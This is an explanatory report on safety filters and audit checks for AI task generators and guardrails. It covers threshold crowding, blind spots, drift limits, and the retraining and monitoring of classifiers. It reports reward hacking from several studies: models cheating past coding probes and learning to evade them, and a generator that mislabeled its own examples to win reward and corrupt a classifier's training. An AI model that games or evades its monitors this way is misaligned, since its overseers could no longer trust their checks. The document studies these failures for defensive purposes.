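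Ball and Haupt did not test whether training a model to avoid rejection causes scores to crowd at the threshold. They measured the share of scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. On jailbreak prompts, this share rose from 87% to 97% for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the reward moved scores away from the middle. But they compared the trained models only with the originals, not with models trained to avoid rejection. The originals had little crowding to begin with, since at least 80% of their scores were already near the extremes on every type of prompt.

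A variant that took the prompt into account increased harmfulness from 0.19 to 0.29 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.14 to 0.27 for the largest. For prompts that a classifier considered unsafe, the variant rewarded answers for being *more* clearly unsafe, on the theory that the filter would then catch them easily. The filter did block far more answers, 305 instead of 33 for the largest model, but it still missed some of the explicitly harmful ones.

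With weak classifiers, the method reduced helpfulness as well as harmfulness. When a 2-billion-parameter classifier replaced Llama Guard, training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's harmfulness from 0.46 to 0.11 and its helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10. Training with a 125-million-parameter classifier also lowered both.

The theorem requires that the chance of harm never falls as the score rises. A blind spot in the classifier breaks this condition. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their reward could increase the kinds of harm that the classifier is confidently wrong about, as it does for the unfamiliar attack in the table.

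### Would it suit a task generator?

Rewarding distance in both directions makes less sense for tasks than for chat answers. In the table, ransomware gets +0.35, more than any safe task, because its score of 0.95 is far from the threshold. The reward would teach the generator to propose explicit malware exercises that the filter rejects. That would be dangerous if the system stored rejected tasks and later mutated them, showed them to the generator as examples or trained another model on them. Even if the system deleted them, the filter would have more unsafe proposals to catch. If the generator and solver share weights, the reward would also train the solver to write requests for malware.

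The theorem does not justify rewarding such tasks. Blocking a harmful chat answer protects the user who asked for it, but blocking a proposed task only returns the system to its previous state. If blocking is worth zero at every score, the system's value in the earlier example is $1-2t$ below the threshold and zero above it, so ransomware is worth no more than the password guesser.

A one-sided version would add the distance only for accepted tasks and give rejected ones zero. Scheduling jobs would then receive 1.00, the encrypting backup 0.72 and ransomware zero. The unfamiliar attack would still get the highest reward, at 1.28, and disguising a task to lower its score would still increase the reward. No known experiment has tested this version on a task generator.

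The theorem's other assumption, that accepted output does not become more valuable as its score rises, may also fail for tasks. If the tasks that teach the solver most have moderately high scores, as harmless security exercises might, the solver would lose useful training when the generator is pushed away from the threshold.

### Stricter thresholds

Lowering the threshold is simpler than redesigning the reward. In the earlier example of a noisy filter, tasks were unsafe above a hazard of 0.6 and the filter's errors had a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows the effect of stricter thresholds in that example, with reward again equal to hazard.

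| Threshold | Safe tasks accepted | Unsafe share of accepted tasks | Chance that the best of 100 is unsafe | Chance that the best of 1,000 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 1.7% | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 0.21% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.013% | 1.3% | 12% |

A stricter threshold therefore helps a great deal if the amount of selection stays the same, but stronger selection removes the benefit. With a threshold of 0.3, choosing the best of 10,000 tasks would again produce an unsafe one about 72% of the time.

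Stricter thresholds also don't fix blind spots. Suppose again that one proposal in 1,000 is of a kind that the filter scores at 0.01 however hazardous it is, and that 40% of these are unsafe. At a threshold of 0.3, those unsafe tasks would make up about 0.13% of all accepted tasks, ten times the share from ordinary false passes. Lowering the threshold further would remove safe tasks while still accepting these unsafe ones.

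A strict filter can wrongly reject a lot of material. At one setting, the coding probe that Wong and colleagues used caught 51% of cheating responses and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. At a stricter setting, it caught 88% but wrongly flagged about 40%. Stricter settings reduced cheating overall, and the researchers recommend them. But in one run with a strict probe, the model never cheated and still learned to avoid the false alarms. By the end, the probe's detection rate on a fixed set of known cheating responses had fallen from 89% to 48%. A strict filter used in the reward may therefore become worse at detecting unsafe tasks even while every task it accepts is safe.

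### Limits on drift

Developers can also limit how far training moves the generator from its starting behaviour. The usual method subtracts a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new distribution of proposals differs from the original. The best generator under this objective proposes task $x$ with probability

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

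where $\pi_0$ is the starting generator and $r$ is the reward. This is the same formula as in the earlier example of crowding below a perfect filter, with $k = 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.02$, about 92% of the accepted tasks there are within 0.05 of the threshold. With $\beta = 0.1$ the share is 40%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it is 15%, close to the 10% expected without any training.

If rewards are between 0 and 1, no task can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was at the start. For $\beta = 0.5$, that is a factor of 7.4, so a generator that began with 0.1% unsafe proposals could not exceed 0.74%. This limit does not depend on the filter's accuracy, so it also applies to unsafe tasks the filter misses. But it restricts useful new tasks just as much. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, which offers little protection.

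Other theoretical results are mixed. Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors in the reward can defeat a divergence penalty. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a case in which optimizing a proxy while staying close to a reference policy provably raises the true reward. It also reports a new penalty that worked better than existing ones. The cheating in Wong and colleagues' experiments and the collapses Pu and colleagues observed both happened despite a divergence penalty, but the coefficients were only 0.001 and 0.01, so these results show little about stronger penalties.

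The hard part is choosing the limit, and Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to set it from data in *Conformal Policy Control*. The user states an acceptable level of risk, and the method calculates how far a new policy may depart from one already known to be safe, using results from the safe policy. They prove that the risk stays within the stated level, and they tested the method on question answering and on designing biological molecules. To apply it to a task generator, developers would need trustworthy safety labels for the starting generator's proposals. If the labels came from the filter itself, the guarantee would cover only the unsafe proposals that the filter can detect.

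### Freezing the generator

The strictest limit is not to train the generator, so its weights cannot adapt to the filter. But in most of the experiments described earlier, the solver learned less when the generator was not trained.

The coding experiments in *CompassPlay* suggest that training without a reward for the generator sometimes lowers performance only slightly. In one run, the researchers trained the model only as a solver, with no reward for proposing tasks. It averaged 55.0% on three coding benchmarks, compared with 56.9% when they also used Absolute Zero's reward for difficulty. On mathematics it scored 48.0%, slightly above the 47.7% with that reward. With the better reward introduced in *CompassPlay*, the model scored 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, so the loss from omitting the reward is larger when the reward is a good one. The generator was not fully frozen, however,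 because it shared weights with the solver and changed as the solver learned.

Freezing the generator also doesn't stop selection among accepted tasks from favouring unsafe ones. In the noisy-filter example with a threshold of 0.5, a system that draws 1,000 accepted tasks from a frozen generator and keeps only the one with the highest reward would almost always keep an unsafe task. To get the full benefit of freezing, developers would have to choose among accepted tasks at random, or at least without strongly favouring the highest rewards.

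## How can drift be noticed and the filter repaired?

An operator can notice drift by comparing the filter's verdicts with checks that are not used in training, especially human review of randomly chosen tasks. Operators usually repair the filter by adding the tasks it wrongly passed to its training data and retraining it. In experiments with related systems, the early rounds of retraining helped most, and no system became fully reliable even with further rounds.

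### What can an operator measure?

Four measures are practical to track during a run: the share of accepted tasks that score just below the threshold, the share that an audit check rejects, the share that people find unsafe in a random sample, and the solver's results on safety tests. The table shows how each would probably respond to five kinds of change. The table's entries are inferences, since nobody has tracked all four measures on a real task generator.

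| What has changed | Crowding below the threshold | Audit rejections | Unsafe share in human sample | Solver's safety results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks pile up at the threshold | rises | little change | no change | little change |
| Ordinary false passes increase | rises | rise | rises | may worsen |
| Tasks enter a blind spot of the filter alone | no change | rise | rises | may worsen |
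| Tasks enter a blind spot that the audit check shares | no change | no change | rises | may worsen |
| Harmless training weakens refusals | no change | no change | no change | worsen |

Crowding is the easiest to track, because the filter already produces the scores. With a threshold of 0.5, the operator could record the share of accepted tasks that score between 0.45 and 0.5 and compare it with the share before training. This warning fails if the generator earns reward for distance from the threshold. A histogram of scores also cannot show the confident errors described earlier, such as an unfamiliar attack that scores 0.02. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models, where good answers and exploitative ones can both score highly. Its detector therefore examines the reward model's internal activations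 as well as the score.

An audit check can catch confident errors if it makes different mistakes from the filter. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded a model's answers with both the judge that supplied its reward and a stronger judge from another model family. The researchers looked for divergence, with the training judge's scores rising as the stronger judge's fell. They ignored the size of the gap between the two judges' scores, because a judge that is always too strict or too lenient shifts its scores by a constant amount.

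Suppose an audit check rejects 3% of the tasks the filter accepts at the start of a run and 9% after 500 steps. If the audit check is equally strict throughout, its strictness cannot explain the rise, but a change in the mix of tasks could. An audit check that wrongly objects to harmless security exercises will reject more tasks if the generator starts writing more of those exercises. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the tasks that the filter accepted and the audit check rejected.

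Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that comparing average scores misses differences among the highest-scoring outputs, which have the most influence on training. An operator could therefore calculate the audit check's rejection rate separately for the tasks that earned the generator the most reward.

Safety tests of the solver measure the harm more directly, but only after the solver has trained on the tasks. They also require the comparison described earlier, with a copy trained on harmless tasks. And they may miss a solver that still refuses openly malicious requests but has become better at writing malware when the purpose is disguised.

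### How many tasks should people review?

If a share $u$ of accepted tasks is unsafe, the chance that $n$ random reviews find at least one is

$$1-(1-u)^n.$$

If 2% of accepted tasks are unsafe, an operator who reviews 150 of them has a probability of $1-0.98^{150}$, or about 95%, of finding at least one, and will find three on average. An operator who finds none can therefore be about 95% confident that the unsafe share is below 2%. The number of reviews needed for this level of confidence is roughly three divided by the unsafe share. If only 0.1% of tasks are unsafe, 150 reviews give the operator a 14% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000.

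Noticing a change takes more reviews than noticing that a problem exists. If the unsafe share doubled from 2% to 4%, the expected number of unsafe tasks in a sample of 150 would rise from three to six. But about 15% of such samples would contain three or fewer, so an operator who looked at one sample could easily miss the change. Reviewers can also miss unsafe tasks in the sample. If they recognize only 80% of them, their chance of finding at least one in a sample of 150 at the original 2% share falls from 95% to 91%, and they may never find unsafe tasks that look harmless to people.

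The calculation assumes that each review is an independent draw from all the accepted tasks. It fails if the operator reviews 150 consecutive tasks and the unsafe ones are concentrated elsewhere in the run. Failures can be concentrated. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a model that carries out office work, reports an audit of 4,352 records of the model's attempts at tasks. All four confirmed cases of cheating came from repeated attempts at the same task. Reviewers who find one false pass should therefore also search for its variants.

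The operator should also sample each task in proportion to how often the solver trains on it. In the earlier noisy-filter example, about 1.7% of a random sample of accepted tasks would be unsafe, but a solver trained only on the best of every 100 would get an unsafe task 81% of the time.

### What should happen after a false pass?

Once reviewers find a kind of false pass, the operator needs to know when it first appeared, because the solver may have trained on similar tasks since then. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI agent that searched a training run's saved outputs for the start of a shortcut. In three successful cases, the agent scanned the whole run, picked out a suspicious pattern, found points before and after it appeared, and narrowed the interval between them. These shortcuts mostly left visible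 traces in wording or structure, so the method may not find subtler ones. An operator who found the starting point could remove the affected tasks and return the solver to an earlier version.

Retraining the filter on false passes alone could make it reject everything that resembles them, including harmless tasks. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) retrains a guard for AI agents over ten rounds on a more balanced mixture. Each round includes attacks that got past the guard, attacks it blocked, attacks from earlier rounds, and permitted actions, including some that the guard wrongly blocked. A separate verifier supplies the labels. The developers aimed for 320 examples per round but kept only 130 to 170, because they preferred a small batch to one with doubtful labels.

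*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail in commercial use that went through six rounds of retraining. In each round, its developers start from the original base model and train it on all the examples accumulated so far. If a round makes the guardrail worse, they can return to the previous version without losing anything else. They deploy a new version only if it passes a fixed set of tests.

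Wolf and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for keeping old data. They trained a small language model to maximize a reward model's score, collected comparisons of its new answers, retrained the reward model and repeated the process for four rounds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. In the first round, strong optimization pushed the larger reward model's scores below zero. By the fourth, those scores stayed positive, but the small reward model's scores were still somewhat too high. Most of the improvement came by the third round.

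Using all comparisons from every round worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Resetting the language model to its starting weights before each round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model instead, it often failed to recover after learning to exploit the old reward model. Developers of a task generator might likewise keep every false pass they find and reset the generator after each repair, although it would lose any useful skill it had gained.

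### A generator that spoiled the filter's training data

Retraining can also make a filter worse. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter classifier and a 7-billion-parameter generator against each other. They first fine-tuned the generator on messages that were difficult for the classifier, leaving out the most difficult 20% as probable errors. The generator then wrote 10,000 new examples to train the classifier. They also used reinforcement learning, in a further step, to reward the generator for examples on which the classifier's prediction differed from the label.

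The table shows the classifier's results on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot. At one threshold, the F1 score combines the share of unsafe messages the classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes the same two shares across all thresholds. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Classifier's training | F1 score | Area under the curve |
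|---|---|---|
| Existing data only | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus examples from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| Plus one round of reinforcement learning for the generator | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Plus two rounds | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning the generator had mixed results. The classifier became better at ranking messages by risk but worse at its fixed threshold, which suggests that developers should recalibrate the threshold after each retraining. On three other test sets, F1 rose by 0.02 to 0.035. Reinforcement learning then did not improve results on ToxicChat, and the second round clearly reduced performance.

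Ilin and colleagues read the generated examples and found out why the reinforcement learning had not helped. The generator had learned to write unsafe messages when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. This earned it a high reward because the classifier appeared to be wrong even when it had labeled the message correctly. Retraining the classifier on these examples trained it to give wrong answers. An independent check of each label would remove this incentive, unless the generator could also write messages that the check mislabeled.

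They also warn against starting with an undertrained classifier. When the classifier had made fewer than three passes through its training data, the generator could exploit its weaknesses with trivial examples. The classifier then overfitted to those examples, learning their peculiarities instead of getting better at recognizing unsafe messages in general.

Other teams had more success. In *DARWIN* (2026), a guard retrained against an evolving attacker caught 95.0% of unsafe inputs on average across nine test sets. A guard trained on the same number of examples from a fixed collection caught 89.6%. When the attacker kept evolving but received no feedback from the current guard, the guard caught 91.7%, so the feedback seems to have made the examples more useful. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) reports that a guardrail trained jointly with its data generator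 outperformed others of similar size by more than 30% on average. The other guardrails also differed in their data and design, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training.

### Do repeated repairs converge?

Several teams have trained one language model to write deceptive requests and another, or the same one, to refuse them. The refusing model, or defender, has a role much like the filter's. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the defender answers every request safely if its contest with the attacker reaches equilibrium, since a defender that answered unsafely could do better by refusing. But the reward model determines what counts as safe, so the proof does not cover that model's mistakes. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes computing an exact equilibrium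 as generally intractable for large language models and approximates one by training the attacker and defender in turn.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest sign that such contests need not settle. One model played both roles, and the two rewards added up to 1 in every exchange. When the model trained only on new exchanges, the average reward for each role oscillated around 0.5 without any upward trend. When it also revisited a pool of past failures, both averages rose.

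The second result does not establish convergence, because the attacker's and defender's rewards for any one exchange cannot both rise. Their averages can rise together only if they cover different exchanges, such as old attacks that the defender has learned to refuse and old goals for which the attacker has found a better approach. The pool grew to about 80 cases for each role by step 75 and then stayed near that size. New cases replaced the solved ones, so the model was still failing in new ways about as fast as it corrected old failures.

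Training still made the model much safer. One standard automated attack succeeded against it 80.4% of the time before training and 2.4% afterwards, or 5.5% if the model could not revisit past failures during training. Wang and colleagues found that the defence was weaker when separate models played the two roles, with the same attack succeeding 6.9% of the time. Wen and colleagues argue that sharing weights is worse, because the roles' opposing goals produce conflicting updates. The two systems differ in too many ways to settle which view is right.

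*FORK* (2026) tested every version of an attacker against every version of a guardrail after four updates to each. Most of the guardrail's gains came early. After that, the average attack success rate stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%, and each new attacker did slightly better against the guardrail it had trained against. With only 65 test cases, some of these improvements amount to a single extra success. No version of the attacker was strongest against every guardrail, which is a reason to test a repaired filter against tasks from old generators as well as the current one.

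A filter's success against its current generator can also be misleading. When Liu and colleagues trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks, it quickly became almost perfect at stopping them but was less effective against others. Disguised harmful requests from one collection succeeded against the original 14-billion-parameter model 74% of the time. The rate fell to 51% after training on fixed attacks and to 37% after training against an attacker that kept changing.

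### Sending uncertain tasks to a stronger check

An operator who expects the filter to keep making mistakes can send doubtful tasks to a slower, more accurate check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested this arrangement on conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. A small classifier screened everything and passed about 10% to a classifier that used roughly three times as much compute. The small classifier was allowed to raise many false alarms because a flag led to a second check instead of a refusal. People trying to break the system found serious weaknesses at about the same rate as when a single large classifier checked everything, but they found only five in one test and two in the other.

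Using the large classifier only for a second check saves more compute when fewer cases need that check. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per case and the large one uses 3, sending 10% of cases to the large one brings the average to 1.3 units per case. Cunningham and colleagues report that the small classifier then accounts for 77% of the total.

Generated tasks that cluster near the threshold would increase the compute needed. In the earlier perfect-filter example, training raised the share of passing tasks within 0.05 of the threshold from 10% to about 40%, or to 92% if training was strong. If the system sent those tasks to the larger classifier, the average compute per passing task would rise from 1.3 to 2.2 times that of the first check alone, or to about 3.8 times with strong training. Once more than two thirds of tasks needed the second check, using the larger classifier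 for everything would take less compute.

A later version of Cunningham and colleagues' system replaced the small classifier with a probe of the protected model's activations. The probe uses almost no extra compute and sent about 5.5% of conversations on to the larger classifier. The larger classifier accounts for nearly all the added compute, so ten times as many uncertain cases would take almost ten times as much. The probe's errors also overlapped less with the larger classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' errors did with each other, and combining the two scores caught more attacks than either alone. A second check that works differently from the first should therefore be more useful than a larger copy of the first.

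Two-stage screening doesn't catch errors the first filter makes confidently. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a version with two thresholds that sends only cases scoring between them to the stronger model, so a dangerous task that scores 0.02 would never reach it. An operator could also send a random 2% of confidently accepted tasks to the stronger check. This would add about 0.06 to the average cost in the example above and give a running estimate of how many such errors there are.

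### Why do audit checks wear out?

An audit check is informative because nothing in training favours tasks that wrongly pass it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a test for AI systems whose goals are misaligned with their developers' intentions. Suppose 90% of training methods produce a misaligned system, and 90% of aligned systems pass the test. If 10% of misaligned systems also pass, then half of the systems that pass are aligned, compared with 10% of all systems. But if developers train every system until it passes, passing no longer distinguishes aligned systems from misaligned ones, and the proportion that are aligned may still be 10%.

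The same thing can happen less obviously when an operator uses an audit check to repair a filter. Suppose the filter has accepted 100 unsafe tasks, and the audit check recognizes 80 of them. The operator retrains the filter on those 80, and it learns to reject them all. The audit check now finds no unsafe tasks, although the filter still accepts the other 20. If the reward favours tasks like those 20, the generator will produce more of them, and neither the filter nor the audit check will detect them. Zhou's comparison with hidden correct answers avoided this problem because its results never influenced training.

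An audit check also becomes somewhat less informative when an operator uses it only to choose between finished repairs. If a useless repair has a 5% chance of passing the audit by luck, an operator who tries 20 useless repairs has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass. A weak check provides little evidence to begin with. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* acknowledges that if only 1% of systems are aligned, and they are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only about 2%.

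Refusing to train on any audit result would waste the best examples for repairing the filter. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve, and that how well developers can still measure alignment depends on the ones they leave out of training. An operator could therefore use one audit check to find examples for retraining and keep a different kind of check only for measurement.

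The operator can use human labels both to retrain the filter and to test it, provided they draw a new random sample after each repair. The old labels can go into the filter's training data, and the operator can test the repaired filter on the new sample, so that it can't pass by memorizing the test. Over many rounds, the generator may still drift towards unsafe tasks that the reviewers fail to recognize. Reviewers with different expertise, or tests that run the finished program in an isolated environment, could reveal some of these.

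## When is pressure on the boundary harmless or useful?

Pressure on a filter's boundary is harmless if the filter makes no mistakes, and some filters for simulated robots make almost none. Tasks near the boundary can even make a solver safer if it earns reward for behaving well on them. Both cases depend on a precise definition of harm, which open-ended task generators usually lack. Researchers disagree about how tightly developers should restrict these generators until they have one.

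### Filters that are correct by construction

The strongest examples come from robotics, where a filter checks each action instead of each task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace dangerous actions with safe ones. An action is dangerous if it could lead to a state from which the robot can no longer be certain of avoiding failure. A car speeding towards a wall may be in such a state well before it hits it. A perfect filter replaces every dangerous action and leaves all others unchanged.

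Oh and colleagues prove that a robot trained behind a perfect safety filter never fails during training, and that any learning algorithm that would normally converge still does. The best policy the robot can learn this way, run with the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that is always safe. This works because the reward depends on the action the robot actually takes. If it steers at a wall and the filter brakes, it earns only the reward for braking, so it gains nothing by testing the filter. The proof assumes that the robot starts in a safe state, that the physics never changes and that a perfect filter exists.

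One study tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to either drive to a goal among pillars or circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. Before each action, the first filter simulated the action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed it only if the car ended up in a known safe state. Because a stationary car is safe, this check is valid even if the manoeuvre is imperfect. With this filter, the car had no safety violations in either task over five training runs. The second filter used a neural network to estimate whether the car was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either of two standard training methods without a filter. With either filter, the car's final performance matched or exceeded that of the standard methods.

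*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that relies on a complete formal model of a small grid world. The software calculates the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions whose risk is above a limit. With limits of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent reached a high reward early in training and seldom slipped into lava. An unfiltered agent also learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training.

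### A learned filter under pressure

A filter can also withstand strong pressure without a guarantee. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned filter on an object that moves along a line. The object is safe within one unit of the centre, but the reward is highest two units away, so the reward always favours moving towards danger. The trained controller moved the object almost to the last point at which it could still brake in time, and kept it safe from every starting position where that was possible. It scored −220.6, close to the −219.4 of the mathematically optimal safe controller, so moving so close to the boundary was the right behaviour here.

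The result depended on how heavily training penalized the filter for choosing unsafe actions. With the maximum penalty halved, the controller stayed safe in 99.99% of episodes. With it cut to a quarter, the controller stayed safe in only 0.01%. Its score still improved to −208.2, so an operator who watched only the score would have mistaken the filter's failure for progress.

The same method worked on a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk without entering areas reserved for people. The robot stayed out in 99.95% of 4,096 episodes, compared with 80.37% without a filter, and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. An older type of filter, which treats the robot as a simple moving point, could match that safety rate but kept at most 90% of the return. Much of the return lost with the older filter was therefore due to its imprecision.

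The learned filter may have held up partly because its training included an exact measure of harm. The simulator reported how far any part of the robot had entered a protected area, so the filter's mistakes became labelled training examples. A classifier that passes a disguised malware task gets no such signal about its mistake.

### Curricula that count safety violations

*Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety limit to the tasks themselves. It starts with a maze in which an ordinary curriculum leads an agent into danger. The agent begins in the bottom-left corner and has to learn to reach goals along the top row, with hazards in between. An existing method, CURROT, gradually moves the practice goals from the start towards the top row. It ignores hazards and places many of the goals among them, so the agent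 either crosses the hazards or stays away and fails the task.

Safe curriculum generation adds a limit on the agent's cost in each task, where cost comes from entering hazards. It starts with the tasks where the agent's cost is lowest. Once the agent is safe on these, the method favours tasks with high reward, and finally it moves towards the target tasks while still requiring low cost and high reward. In the maze, this moved the goals up a safe corridor on the right.

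They compared the method with eight others in three environments, using ten training runs in the maze and five in each of the other two. It was the only method whose typical run reached zero final cost and the highest success rate in all three. In each environment, it also had the fewest violations during training among the methods that reached both. Some methods had fewer violations but did not reliably learn the task. When the researchers removed the first phase in an environment where the agent pushes a box, several runs ended with unsafe policies.

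This filter evaluates a task by what the solver does on it, so it could catch the earlier request to speed up a program, which looks harmless but rewards the solver for deleting security checks. But the system would need a way to count the deletion as unsafe, and the solver would have to delete the checks at least once. Koprulu and colleagues also give no guarantee about how many violations occur during training.

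### Searching the boundary on purpose

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, deliberately train a simulated robot's controller near the safety boundary. After initial training, they record 1,000 runs and mark those that break a safety rule. They use these runs to estimate two regions of states, a smaller one they are confident is safe and a larger one that also includes doubtful states. A neural network generates new states in the gap between the two regions. They then train the controller further from starting points likely to lead into that gap.

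The method also calculates a range for the probability that the controller breaks the rule. The table shows this range for a four-legged robot and a cart that balances a pole.

| Training | Four-legged robot | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 11–41% | 21–48% |
| More ordinary training | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| Adversarial curriculum | 9–24% | 10–19% |
| Practice in the gap | 9–18% | 10–15% |

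Practice in the gap lowered the upper limit more than any of the six alternatives tested, and average reward rose too. The boundary was useful because the controller's safety was most uncertain there. The controller is still far from safe, since it might break its safety rule in 18% of runs.

Statistical guarantees of this kind also take many runs to tighten. Suppose the researchers estimate a region using 11 adjustable parameters and see no violations in 1,000 runs. Their theorem would then bound the violation rate below about 2.4%, with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The guarantee assumes that later runs resemble the recorded ones. A generator that searches for unusual tasks would break that assumption, and it might concentrate on whatever unsafe cases remain.

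### What open-ended generators lack

All these methods start with a formal definition of harm. Oh and colleagues use a function of the robot's state that is negative whenever the robot has failed. Koprulu and colleagues assign a cost to hazards, and Prashant and Easwaran use a rule that labels each run safe or unsafe. The possible states are also known in advance, and a simulator can show what happens after each action.

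Nobody has a comparable function for generated coding tasks. It would have to measure how far a backup utility is from ransomware, and from kinds of malware that don't exist yet. The harm from a coding task may also not occur until months later, when someone asks the trained model for malware, whereas a robot's collision happens in the simulation that the filter monitors.

Developers can still use guarantees for part of the problem. They can run generated programs on an isolated computer with no network connection, which limits the damage a program can do while it runs but does not affect what the solver learns from it. They can also restrict the generator to tasks that cannot express the harm they are worried about. A generator that can only arrange walls in a maze cannot produce malware, however strongly its reward favours new and difficult tasks. But this restriction gives up the variety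 that makes a language-model generator attractive.

### Rare tasks that teach the right goal

A generator that looks for a solver's failures can also correct them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In their main example, a simulated mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner of the maze. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese, and only mazes with the cheese elsewhere can show which goal it learned.

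If the cheese is rarely outside the corner, training on randomly sampled mazes may not teach the mouse to look for it. Suppose such mazes make up 1% of training, and finding the cheese is worth at most 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training may get within 0.01 of the optimum without correcting the mistake. But the mouse's regret on one of the rare mazes can be close to 1. A generator that maximizes regret would therefore keep choosing those mazes until the mouse learned to look for the cheese.

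Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in an ideal case. If an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its average return is within the same margin of the best possible on any later mixture of mazes. This assumes the agent can see the whole maze. Otherwise, the result needs a correction for regret that no policy can remove.

The experiments used three grid worlds and varied the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With random sampling, agents in two of the worlds pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were revealing. In the third, about 1% was enough. PLR and ACCEL, the two regret-based methods tested, usually found the revealing levels and replayed them more often. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, every version of these methods taught the right goal when only 1% of levels were revealing. ACCEL with exact regret was robust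 in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested.

The methods did worse when they had to estimate regret from experience. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling in the most complex world, where the agent collects keys and opens chests, and the wrong goal is to collect more keys than it needs. The agent rarely got a high return by chance on revealing levels, so the estimate did not capture how much better the agent could have done. ACCEL also could not help when the original levels included no revealing ones, unless its random edits could create them.

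A similar approach might help a language model that has learned the wrong rule for refusing requests. Suppose a coding model refuses requests that contain alarming words rather than requests for harmful programs. It would refuse to help a user "attack" their own test server but comply with a calmly worded request for ransomware. A safety filter might score both requests near its boundary, so a strict filter could remove the examples that would correct the model.

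Whether those examples help depends on the solver's reward. A solver rewarded for completing the server test and refusing the ransomware can learn the right rule, but one rewarded only for working code learns from the ransomware task to write ransomware. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on the rare levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong on those levels. Developers could therefore keep boundary tasks out of the ordinary curriculum and have people decide the right response to each one. The labelled tasks could then be used to train both the solver and the filter.

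### Does control reduce creativity?

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that the freedom that makes a search creative also makes it hard to control. In an ordinary search, the designer states the desired result and rewards progress towards it. In an open-ended search, the designer chooses incentives and starting conditions and hopes that something valuable will emerge. Biological evolution, for example, eventually produced human intelligence by rewarding survival and reproduction, without rewarding intelligence directly.

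One thought experiment compares two societies that are trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share every result. In the other, a central agency controls what they study and share. The controlled society may never make the necessary discoveries, while the free one may also discover new weapons. A filter might similarly block useful discoveries, because nobody can reliably tell early on which ideas will matter. The potential of deep neural networks, for example, was unclear to AI researchers for many years. A filter that rejects a strange task could also prevent the search from reaching everything it would later have built on that task.

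Ecoffet and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether people can steer such processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia to solve an ecological problem failed to solve it and caused havoc. The paper offers few confident recommendations and mostly proposes experiments.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper first released in 2025, take a firmer view. They argue that developers must address the safety of open-ended AI agents before deploying them. A system that keeps producing new things will eventually produce some that its overseers could not have predicted, so a safety test passed today says little about later output. In their notation, the estimated risk of an output $A$ is

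$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t],$$

where $h$ is harm and $M_t$ is what the observer has learned by time $t$. Certification fails if one output has a risk below the accepted limit but a later one has a risk above it.

This is a good argument against certifying a generator once and never checking it again. It is weaker against a filter that checks every task, because that filter could reject the later, riskier output. The formula does not cover the harder problem of outputs that the filter misclassifies as safe.

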